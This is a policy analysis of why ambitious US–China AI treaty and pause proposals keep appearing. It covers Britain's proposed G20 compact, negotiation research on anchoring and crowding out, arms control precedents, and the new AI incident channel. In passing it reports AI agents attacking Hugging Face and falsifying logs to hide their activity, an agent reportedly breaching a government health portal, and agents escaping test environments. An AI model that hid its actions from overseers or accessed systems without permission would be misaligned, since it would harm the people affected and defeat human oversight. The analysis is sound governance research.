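Neither government has moved towards a cap, a pause or a shared laboratory since 2023, yet new proposals for them keep appearing. Critics suspect that proponents are copying the Cold War or writing for Western audiences. Proponents mostly say that nothing smaller would work, and that governments will need a finished text when a crisis comes. For campaigners and researchers, the proponents' explanation fits the record better than the critics'. It fits company leaders and politicians less well.

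### A chronology since 2023

| Date | Proposal | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for a six-month pause | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| October–November 2023 | The MAGIC consortium, then a draft treaty for a global compute cap | Britain hosts the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |
| October 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | OpenAI has just released o1, its first "reasoning" model |
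| January 2025 | The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump returns to office |
| October–November 2025 | FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, then MIRI's draft agreement | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' letter | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay, the bills to ban superintelligence and the first British plan | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
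| 30 November 2026 | Britain's "Manchester Compact" | A cyberattack has just disrupted a British ministry |

The short appeals tend to follow events closely. FLI published its letter the month GPT-4 came out, and the employees published theirs the month of the Hugging Face attack. The detailed plans, *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft, followed no serious incident, and texts of that length take months to write.

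Dates alone are weak evidence of why people made a proposal, however, because developers release notable models so often that a proposal from almost any month would seem to follow one. What the authors wrote, and what they did afterwards, is better evidence.

### A danger with no smaller remedy

If people make ambitious proposals because they think the danger is so great, they should be able to explain why smaller steps would fail. They should also become less enthusiastic about them if they come to think the danger is smaller.

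MIRI passes the first test. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* considers smaller steps that would let AI research continue but make it possible to shut it down later. It advises against this because MIRI's researchers think the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, also argues for stopping soon because nobody knows where the line is between safe AI and superintelligence. MIRI still works on the smaller steps, in case governments prefer them.

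The second test is harder to apply, because people rarely announce that they have become less worried. But the researcher behind Forethought's Intelsat-style project has grown more hesitant about it since writing the plan, partly because the danger now seems smaller to them. They think it more likely than before that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

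Not everyone who fears AI proposes a treaty, though. Matt Sheehan shares much of MIRI's worry but proposes parallel measures, mainly because he thinks binding agreements are out of reach for now. The threat model explains why MIRI thinks a small remedy is useless, but to propose a large one, an author also has to believe that it is possible, or at least worth describing.

### Borrowed treaties

Much of the wording in these proposals comes from nuclear treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the draft's Article I, which bans the parties from building superintelligence, follows Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues also expect a real agreement to leave many numbers out of the main text, just as the nuclear treaty left inspection details to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

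MIRI's proposal follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty less closely than it appears to. Article I of the treaty forbids the nuclear powers to hand over their weapons or help other countries make them, but lets them keep their own. MIRI's proposal would forbid every party to build superintelligence, including the two countries closest to it.

Forethought started from a satellite organisation and MIRI from arms control, but both would ban frontier training without the new body's approval. If the templates had determined the proposals, these demands should have differed. Both groups seem to have chosen the aim first and then looked for a precedent. Scher and colleagues say as much about their own draft, since their reasons for expecting it to work are often specific to AI.

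Precedents still make a proposal easier to write and defend, so they probably increase the number of proposals. They may also make treaties look more natural than they are. An author can draft fifteen articles fairly quickly by adapting nuclear agreements, but has no similar model for getting two rival governments to want a treaty.

### Who the proposals are for

Another explanation is that the proposals are really written for Western publics and funders, so a refusal from Beijing does their authors little harm. An author writing for that audience would not need Chinese co-authors or answers to Chinese objections, and would avoid terms that Western readers dislike.

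Four MIRI researchers wrote MIRI's draft. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that many people, including members of both chambers of Congress, had asked what legislation would help. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The employees' letter likewise came from Western laboratories. Chinese scientists did sign the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but those contain red lines and principles, not numerical limits.

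The proposals are more mixed in how they treat Chinese objections. MIRI would end most chip controls between members and give Beijing a veto. Goldstein and Salib, one of whom works at the University of Hong Kong, would give China about half of a joint laboratory's computing power for running models. But Amodei wants to keep the chip controls that Beijing resents most. Forethought counts "fewer concessions to authoritarian countries" as an advantage of its project over one led by the UN, where Beijing wants AI governance to be based.

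MIRI's terms are also unlikely to please Americans. The draft would end the US lead and let Chinese inspectors help decide what American companies may train. An author who wanted only approval at home could have left these terms out.

A more ordinary reason to write for Washington first is that the United States has most of the computing power and the leading companies, and American campaigners can lobby Congress but not the Politburo. This focus makes sense if someone else is persuading Beijing, but it leaves a serious gap if nobody is. The suspicion about funders would need evidence from outside the texts, such as grants that reward bold proposals over practical ones.

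People who publish ambitious proposals lose little if the proposals fail. Forethought's plan, for instance, comes from a line of research that its author doesn't currently intend to continue. This helps explain why people keep publishing such plans, but it would make modest proposals just as easy to publish.

### What Chinese officials' words add

Some critics think proponents mistake Chinese talk of human control for a willingness to accept limits. If that explained the proposals, they would come after such talk and rely on it. But FLI asked for a pause seven months before Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative. Amodei assumes that China will not stop, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

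People who want to show that Beijing might negotiate, as the Center for American Progress does, are more tempted to make this mistake. Chinese statements make the case for an agreement look stronger, but most of the proposals would exist without them.

### Promises that depend on others

A company leader can support a joint pause and keep building, because the pause begins only when everyone else agrees. If this is why leaders endorse such ideas, we would expect them to make conditional promises more readily than unconditional ones.

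Elon Musk fits this description well. He signed FLI's letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei's record is less clear. Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to admit outside evaluators, while the slowdown in his September essay depends on others. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, had halted some training that summer without waiting for its rivals.

Waiting for others is also sometimes the right policy. If a company's rivals would overtake it, stopping alone might do little for safety, and an honest leader would say much the same as a cynical one. The halts, though short, are better evidence of sincerity than the essays.

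This explanation can't account for most of the chronology, because the detailed plans from 2023 to 2025 came from campaigners and researchers, who had no frontier model training of their own to stop.

### Texts for a crisis

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how ideas get onto the US government's agenda. Officials notice problems, specialists work out solutions, and the political mood changes, mostly independently of one another. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, often after a crisis or an election. It usually closes quickly, so specialists need a solution ready beforehand. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of urban mass transit offered it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for pollution, then for the energy crisis.

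Several authors admit that their plan can't pass yet but keep it in circulation, as one would expect if they were preparing for a time when it could. MIRI says its draft is for a world whose leaders have "woken up" to the danger. Scher and colleagues expect awareness of the danger to grow, and they published the agreement in November 2025, followed by the summary in May 2026 and a conference version in July. Forethought also wants a design ready before the politics change.

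These statements don't rule out the threat model as an explanation, since someone who believes that only a worldwide halt would work has good reason to have one drafted before the crisis. But they show that Beijing's or Washington's current refusal is weak evidence that the authors are naive, because most of them know about it.

It is unclear whether the strategy works. There was an opportunity of sorts in 2026, after Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, but the two governments responded with release controls and an incident channel rather than anything from the treaty drafts. Members of Congress did take up the ambitious ideas in bills to ban superintelligence, but neither government has backed those ideas.

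Supporters can reply that the alarm in 2026 wasn't great enough to lead to a treaty. That may be right, but they could say the same after any crisis that didn't lead to one. Their case would be stronger if they said in advance what kind of event should be enough.

### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Britain is about to take over the G20 presidency from the United States. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

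On 1 September a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Burnham announced his plan about three weeks later and presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He set out the details on 30 November, after Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. Beijing has never proposed a limit on AI capability.

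The plan is ambitious in its membership more than in its content. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

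None of these is a cap or a pause, although Burnham's fears resemble those of people who want one. In the letter he cited, Britain's AI Security Institute said, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. So even a government that takes loss of control seriously may ask for much less than MIRI does.

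Kingdon's account fits the British case well, because the plan existed before the crisis that made it urgent. Shortly before Burnham took office in July, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. The previous government had already discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which draws on a long report by Politico. In late November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. One source told Politico that this was when he decided things were getting serious, and another said his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. In their hurry, Burnham's team wrote their own principles, although campaigners had spent three years preparing treaties.

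Burnham also draws on a historical precedent, though not a nuclear one. Enikos reports that he hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2008 and 2009, when Brown used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis.

The plan also shows how a government, like a company, can make its own action depend on what others do. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Similarly, Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 without planning a specific AI law, and said afterwards that it had shown "the political will and the capability to control this technology", Quartz reported. While it seeks agreement, Burnham's government has also budgeted another £500 million for testing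 frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting public services.

Like other countries that depend on American or Chinese models, Britain wants a say in how the two powers develop them, a motive that American campaigners lack. When Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable model in June, it caused what Manthorpe calls a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Someone familiar with Burnham's plan told Politico that success would be a huge win for middle powers. In return, Britain can offer the help of its institute, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help with testing models.

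Parts of the plan could still win support from both powers. Xi has called for human control of AI in almost the same words as the plan, and a G20 agreement would suit Beijing better than one among Western allies. Trump has spoken of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to Enikos, British officials envisage two stages. The first would be technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

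The broadcaster Marr, in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, agrees with Burnham about the danger but points out that Trump isn't interested, and that Britain would need China even if he were. A member of Burnham's party told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knows what Britain wants from the G20. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but a former British G20 negotiator expects detailed talks to begin only next year. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit opens on 14 December, which would at least give Washington and Beijing something specific to accept or refuse.

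## Do large demands help or hurt smaller agreements?

Most people who propose ambitious AI plans know that neither government will accept them soon, so the plans' practical value depends partly on how they affect smaller agreements. Supporters may hope that a call to ban superintelligence (in the research sense) will make an incident channel look like an easy concession. Anchoring is the pull of an opening demand on a negotiation's final outcome. Sceptics fear crowding out, in which one measure uses up the attention, effort or political capital that another needs. Psychologists have tested versions of both ideas, and the history of arms control offers rougher evidence.

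### Starting with a large request

In three experiments for *First offers as anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had volunteers negotiate as buyers and sellers. Whoever made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. But the advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on facts inconsistent with that offer, such as what the opponent would do if the talks failed.

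Galinsky says in a Columbia Business School article that making the first offer works best for negotiators who know the market value of what they are negotiating over, its value to the other side and its value to themselves. An AI pause has no market value, and Washington can only guess what continued development is worth to Beijing.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues studied a related tactic in 1975, making a large request before a smaller one. They asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17 percent agreed. They asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years, and everyone refused. When the same person then asked these students about the zoo trip, 50 percent agreed. Cialdini called this the "door-in-the-face" technique. He thought the students saw the smaller request as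 a concession and felt they should make one in return.

In a second experiment from the same paper, which is more relevant to AI, one person made the large request and a different person made the small one. About 11 percent of students agreed to the small request, compared with about 32 percent of those who heard only the small request. Each group had about 20 people, so the drop could be partly chance, but there was no sign that one person's extreme request helped someone else's modest one.

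Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the zoo experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and got similar results. According to an account on the website of SPSP, a society for social psychologists, they approached 410 people in Cologne, while the original had 72 participants.

The average effect across all studies is much smaller than in the zoo experiment. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* gives a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting a yes, based on 89 comparisons. If half of all the people asked say yes, roughly 57 percent agree after a large request and 43 percent without one. The correlation with whether people actually do what they were asked is 0.08, or about 54 percent against 46.

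Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2020) draw on four earlier meta-analyses to report that making a large request before a smaller one works best when the same person makes both requests, face to face, for the same beneficiary and for a good cause. In their own experiment, the effect was weaker when the requester treated the first refusal as acceptable. A campaigner who publishes a treaty draft and admits that governments will reject it meets few of these conditions.

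### When an extreme demand ends the talks

An opening demand can also be so extreme that the other side leaves. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Martin Schweinsberg and co-authors, 2012) found in both of its experiments that extreme first offers offended the people who received them and made them more likely to walk away, although how often they did so depended on the negotiators' power. When the two sides did reach a deal, an extreme offer could still improve the terms for the side that made it.

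Suppose a moderate opening leads to a deal worth 50 points 90% of the time, for an average of 45. An extreme opening that raises the deal's value to 60 is better only if the talks succeed more than 75% of the time. For the incident channel, an extreme opening would usually be worse, because the channel has few terms that a tough opening could improve and most of its value comes from existing.

Tough openings can also damage later talks. *Winning a battle but losing the war* found that anchoring raised a negotiator's profit in a single deal but made the other person less willing to negotiate with them again. Anchoring also led to more failed negotiations in a simulated market. This matters for Washington and Beijing because they have to negotiate repeatedly and often send the same officials to discuss trade and AI.

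### Radical demands and public support

A large demand could also help by making moderate campaigners look reasonable to the public. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on whether a radical flank helps or harms a movement's moderates. The larger experiment was about the climate movement.

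Participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and buildings over 15 years, and in others it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The researchers separately varied its tactics, from peaceful marches to damaging property and throwing stones at cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and rated that group.

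When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 points out of 100. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support. The earlier experiment, on animal rights, gave the same result, although in that experiment a radical agenda made participants identify somewhat more with the moderate group.

Most campaigners for an AI treaty have radical aims and conventional tactics, such as open letters, draft laws and meetings with legislators. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect their demands to help moderates. They give little reason to expect harm either, since participants did not turn against moderate groups or the wider cause. But Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour positive effects, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, dislike of the radicals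 might affect their view of the moderates.

Other studies also suggest that radical tactics reduce support for the people who use them. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' cause. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 participants. In an American experiment with 455, it lowered support for the radicals without raising support for moderates. Breaking into a data centre would therefore be a risky way to build support for the incident channel.

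### When a small measure displaces a large one

Crowding out can also work in the other direction, with a smaller measure reducing support for a larger one. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether a cheap climate "nudge" reduced support for an effective policy, a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The nudge enrolled households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out.

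| Who took part | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax alongside the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online, choosing what to enact | 70 percent | 55 percent |
| About 400 people online, with the tax's costs spelled out | 45 percent | 26 percent |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76 percent | 59 percent |

The effect disappeared when the nudge was about retirement savings, so a general reluctance to enact two policies at once does not explain it. People seem to have treated the original nudge as a cheaper answer to the same problem. Putting the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86 percent, so in these experiments only the small measure reduced support for the other.

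In the last experiment, 60 percent of participants supported the tax after considering the nudge. Support for the tax rose to 72 percent when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, while support for the nudge hardly changed.

This should worry campaigners for a joint limit on AI more than supporters of the incident channel. Voters who hear that Washington and Beijing have an AI safety agreement might conclude that the governments have dealt with the danger. Officials could reduce that effect without making the channel less popular by saying plainly that it doesn't limit anyone's AI development. But the experiments used hypothetical choices, and legislators also have to consider donors, parties and elections.

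### Four arms control cases

Arms control provides cases with real governments and stakes, but nobody can observe what would have happened in them without the large demand.

| Large demand | Smaller agreement | Likely effect on the smaller agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None close to completion | No clear effect |
| General and complete disarmament, 1959–62 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 | Helped slightly |
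| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Delayed it, then helped negotiators finish quickly |
| Zero option, 1981 | A compromise on missiles in Europe, 1982 | Probably made it harder, but the large demand later succeeded |

The Baruch Plan would have created an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country could have vetoed punishment for a violation, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December 1946 a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

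Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report behind the Baruch Plan, thought Bernard Baruch's added demand to punish violators would almost certainly make Moscow refuse. His view fits the experiments on extreme offers. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and might well have rejected a milder plan too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites without owning them, was founded in 1957 and grew out of a different American proposal. There is no good evidence that the Baruch Plan delayed it.

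The disarmament talks had an even larger aim. In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed at the United Nations that all countries abolish their armed forces within four years. By the spring of 1962 both superpowers had presented plans in Geneva for disarming in stages. They could not agree on inspections, partly because the United States wanted to check the weapons each side kept as well as the ones it destroyed, which the Soviet Union called spying.

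The first stage of the American plan included rapid communication between heads of government. In the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. Negotiators in Geneva then agreed on a hotline, and the two countries signed the agreement in June 1963. The crisis was the main reason, but the disarmament talks had already produced a written proposal and brought the negotiators together. The much larger demand for disarmament did not prevent the smaller agreement. The same Geneva committee later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

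A comprehensive test ban came closer to success. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958, but the Americans feared that seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviets offered three.

In April 1959 President Eisenhower suggested starting with a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both proposals. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and the three governments completed the text in under two weeks. Holding out for a comprehensive ban may have delayed the partial one by up to four years, although the Soviet Union also wanted to keep testing. The long talks did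 eventually help, because the countries learned from them which tests they could monitor without inspectors.

The partial ban may also have made a comprehensive one harder to reach. The superpowers moved their tests underground, which ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. The inspection dispute might have blocked a comprehensive ban anyway, but with less public alarm, governments had less reason to resolve the dispute.

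The zero option is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of ambitious AI agreements. In 1981 NATO was preparing to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles. Under the zero option, Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Many experts called this unrealistic, because the Soviet Union would have to destroy existing missiles while the United States only cancelled planned ones. Some suspected that officials in Washington had designed the offer to be refused.

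In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva that would have let each side keep 75 launchers in Europe. Both governments rejected it. Some of Reagan's officials preferred to hold out for zero, so the large demand probably made the compromise harder to accept in Washington, but the Soviet refusal alone might have been enough to prevent a deal. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived.

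Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted Reagan's 1981 demand to eliminate intermediate-range land-based missiles, which shows that a demand that looks hopeless can become a treaty within six years. The INF Treaty of 1987 went further than Reagan had first asked, banning all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

Reagan led one of the negotiating governments and had missiles to give up, two advantages that people who draft AI treaties lack. He also needed a new Soviet leader who wanted to end an expensive arms race.

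These four cases are famous, not a random sample. People remember the zero option partly because it worked, while many other extreme demands probably failed and left little record. The cases do show that a large demand can coexist with a smaller agreement for years, and that it does harm mainly when a government refuses the smaller agreement in the hope of getting more.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

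Anchoring is probably weaker between governments than in bargaining experiments, where volunteers usually negotiate alone, over a price, for less than an hour. Diplomats bring written instructions and have months to think about the other side's weaknesses, which is roughly the kind of thinking that removed the first-offer advantage in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. States also can't walk away from each other as easily as volunteers can. After the Soviet walkout of 1983, talks resumed in 1985.

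A price also lies on a single scale, so a high offer can pull the result upwards, but many AI measures don't share a scale. Demanding a very low compute cap might lead the two governments to agree on a somewhat higher one. An incident channel is a different kind of measure, so the same demand is unlikely to determine which incidents they report or how quickly.

The most important difference is that most ambitious AI proposals come from people outside the talks. MIRI can't make a concession on Washington's behalf. If Bessent asks Beijing for an incident channel, Chinese officials have no reason to see that as a concession, because he never made MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt. For the same reason, they are unlikely to end the talks over a think tank's draft.

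Outsiders can still affect what officials think is possible. Beijing might also mistake an American company's proposal for its government's, or use it as evidence of hostile intentions. After Amodei's September essay, Chinese state media accused him of planning containment, yet the two governments agreed on the incident channel about two weeks later. That is only one episode, but it suggests that Beijing can reject an outsider's plan without pulling back from the official talks.

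### When to expect anchoring or crowding out

Anchoring is most likely when the party making the large demand can also settle for less, both measures lie on the same scale, and the other side has no firm estimate of its own. The demand also must not be so large that it drives the other side away. Crowding out is most likely when both measures need the same officials, legislative time or public pressure, especially if a government refuses the smaller measure until it gets the larger one.

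The table applies these conditions to three sources of large AI demands.

| | Campaigners' treaty drafts | Bills in Congress | A government's demand at the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the same party settle for less? | Not on a government's behalf | Yes | Yes |
| Are the large and small measures on one scale? | Rarely | Sometimes | Depends on the demand |
| Could the demand end US–China talks? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
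| Do the measures compete for the same people or time? | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Most likely result | Little effect either way | Some anchoring, some competition for time | The strongest effects, good or bad |

Anchoring could probably help most in Congress. Sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence could later accept audits or incident reports instead, and the same legislators would vote on the ban and the weaker measures. Limits based on training compute also lie on a single scale, so a bill that starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could end with a higher, less strict one. But the ban could take up committee time that Representative Trahan's milder bill needs, especially if the ban's sponsors vote against anything weaker.

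A formal American demand for a compute cap at the talks would be riskier than any campaigner's draft. Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to contain China, and the Treasury's small team would have less time to define what counts as a serious incident. The demand might help if Washington offered to relax export controls in return, since Beijing would then have a reason to make a counteroffer instead of leaving the talks.

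The hotline went ahead after the disarmament plan failed because the two governments could sign it separately. If Washington and Beijing made the incident channel part of a package with a cap, a dispute over chip numbers could hold up both.

Campaigners for a cap face the opposite risk if the channel comes first. The channel would hurt their cause most if the public thought it had solved the problem of losing control of AI, and least if officials described it as a way of sharing warnings. Politicians who announce agreements usually want credit for something bigger, so campaigners will probably have to point out the channel's limits themselves.

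## What happened to the smaller measures

The AI talks are a more direct test of crowding out than the arms control cases. If the ambitious proposals had crowded out the small measures, officials would have spent time on those proposals, or the small measures would have slowed as calls for a treaty or a pause grew. There is little sign of either. Most of the small measures stalled or remain unfinished, but mostly for other reasons.

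| Measure | Furthest point reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dedicated AI talks in Geneva | One round, in May 2024 |
| Human control over nuclear weapons use | Affirmed by both leaders in Lima, November 2024 |
| Incident channel | Announced by both governments in September 2026, with no public sign that it works yet |
| Exchange of model-testing practice | Expected by Bessent, with no published results |
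| Shared risk terms | Proposed by the Chinese researcher Liu Chong |
| Contact between AI safety bodies | Suggested by outside experts |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Announced by Bessent, with no joint text found |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting was about military uses of AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation was more political. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

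The Lima statement followed six months later. According to Sullivan, the two countries took more than a year to agree on its one sentence, so work on it must have begun before the Geneva meeting. That meeting was about military AI, so it may have helped produce the statement more than its reputation suggests. The statement required little of either country, since it set up no inspections or further meetings, and neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike.

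Trump took office two months after Lima, and the American officials who had run the talks left government. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue.

### How the incident channel came about

In May, Bessent mainly talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By September he also wanted a way to report accidents. On 20 September he proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The next day he told CNBC that both sides had agreed to it, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Beijing had not yet said so, but both governments confirmed the channel in writing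 six days after the proposal, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

China's Commerce Ministry calls the New York session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. The session took place during the eighth round of trade talks, and the ministry said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House presents the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" here means AI in general) as a result of the leaders' summit, held a few days later. In practice, the trade negotiators also have to arrange the AI meetings.

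### Did the November session take place?

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. VOA expected the talks around the Shenzhen summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November, eight days after Trump and Xi met. The newspaper said both sides had confirmed the date but did not name an official who had done so. It also reported that the two teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants.

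News searches up to 4 December found no report that the session took place. Officials may have cancelled it, moved the date or met quietly, so nobody can yet credit the session with a result.

The experts VOA interviewed would have counted even an exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks as a success. Officials could share this without issuing a public statement, so the lack of one is weak evidence of failure. A published definition or a named contact office would be much better evidence of progress.

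The trade officials' meetings have been easier to follow. A new US–China trade council met for the first time on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Its agricultural working group met in Beijing for two days in late November, and the Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the day after it ended, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*.

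### What the channel still lacks

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November but did not say whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

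Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company first has to notice, which may take time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The company then has to tell the US government, an American official has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing has to receive the warning and know what to do with it. The two governments have publicly agreed only that there should be a line of communication between them.

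They first need to define an incident, and the experts who spoke to VOA suggested different definitions. Paul Triolo, the technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent has reportedly breached an Australian government health data portal. A similar breach in China would fit Triolo's definition, but might not fit Chan's if it did no serious damage.

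Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents are easier to report because a government can admit one without admitting hostile intent. With attacks, it is less clear who should warn whom. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American bank, the bank would find out first, and the Chinese developer might never know.

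The threshold for a warning is a separate problem. If it depends on damage, the warning comes after the harm. If it depends on behaviour, such as an agent leaving its test environment, officials hear sooner but also get many warnings about events that turn out to be harmless. A scale with several levels would help. Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, while a minor breach could presumably go to technical staff.

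Triolo expects the channel to need some dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He also recommends a domestic reporting duty. Without one, an official can pass on only what a company chooses to disclose or what intelligence agencies discover.

Even with staff and reporting rules, each side would have to decide how much to tell the other. If one side explained exactly how an agent escaped, the other could use the explanation to stop the agent, but also to exploit the same weakness. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect such information. They could perhaps first send a short notice of which systems are at risk and how to shut the agent out, and explain the technical details later.

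### The fit score

The channel gets full marks as the governments announced it. A channel that required companies to report would be more useful, but neither government has answered the questions it raises.

| Test | Channel as announced | Channel with mandatory company reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's stated position | 2: has agreed to it | 2: asked in 2025 for shared information on threats and an emergency response |
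| The US administration's stated position | 2: proposed it | 1: accepts alerts, but has not said whether companies would have to report |
| Adoption in the United States | 2: the president can order officials to run it | 1: existing law might support a reporting duty, but Congress may have to act |
| Lead and lag | 2: limits nobody's development | 1: depends on how much a report reveals about an unreleased model |
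| **Total** | **8 out of 8** | **5 out of 8** |

The first score gives some support to the four tests, since both governments accepted the channel. But the score falls by three points once someone has to supply the channel with information. The remaining political difficulty is therefore greater than the announcement suggests, though still much smaller than for any of the four ambitious proposals.

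### Two accounts of military AI

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is much more specific than the Chinese one.

| | Bessent's account | The Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military decisions | AI security risks in general |
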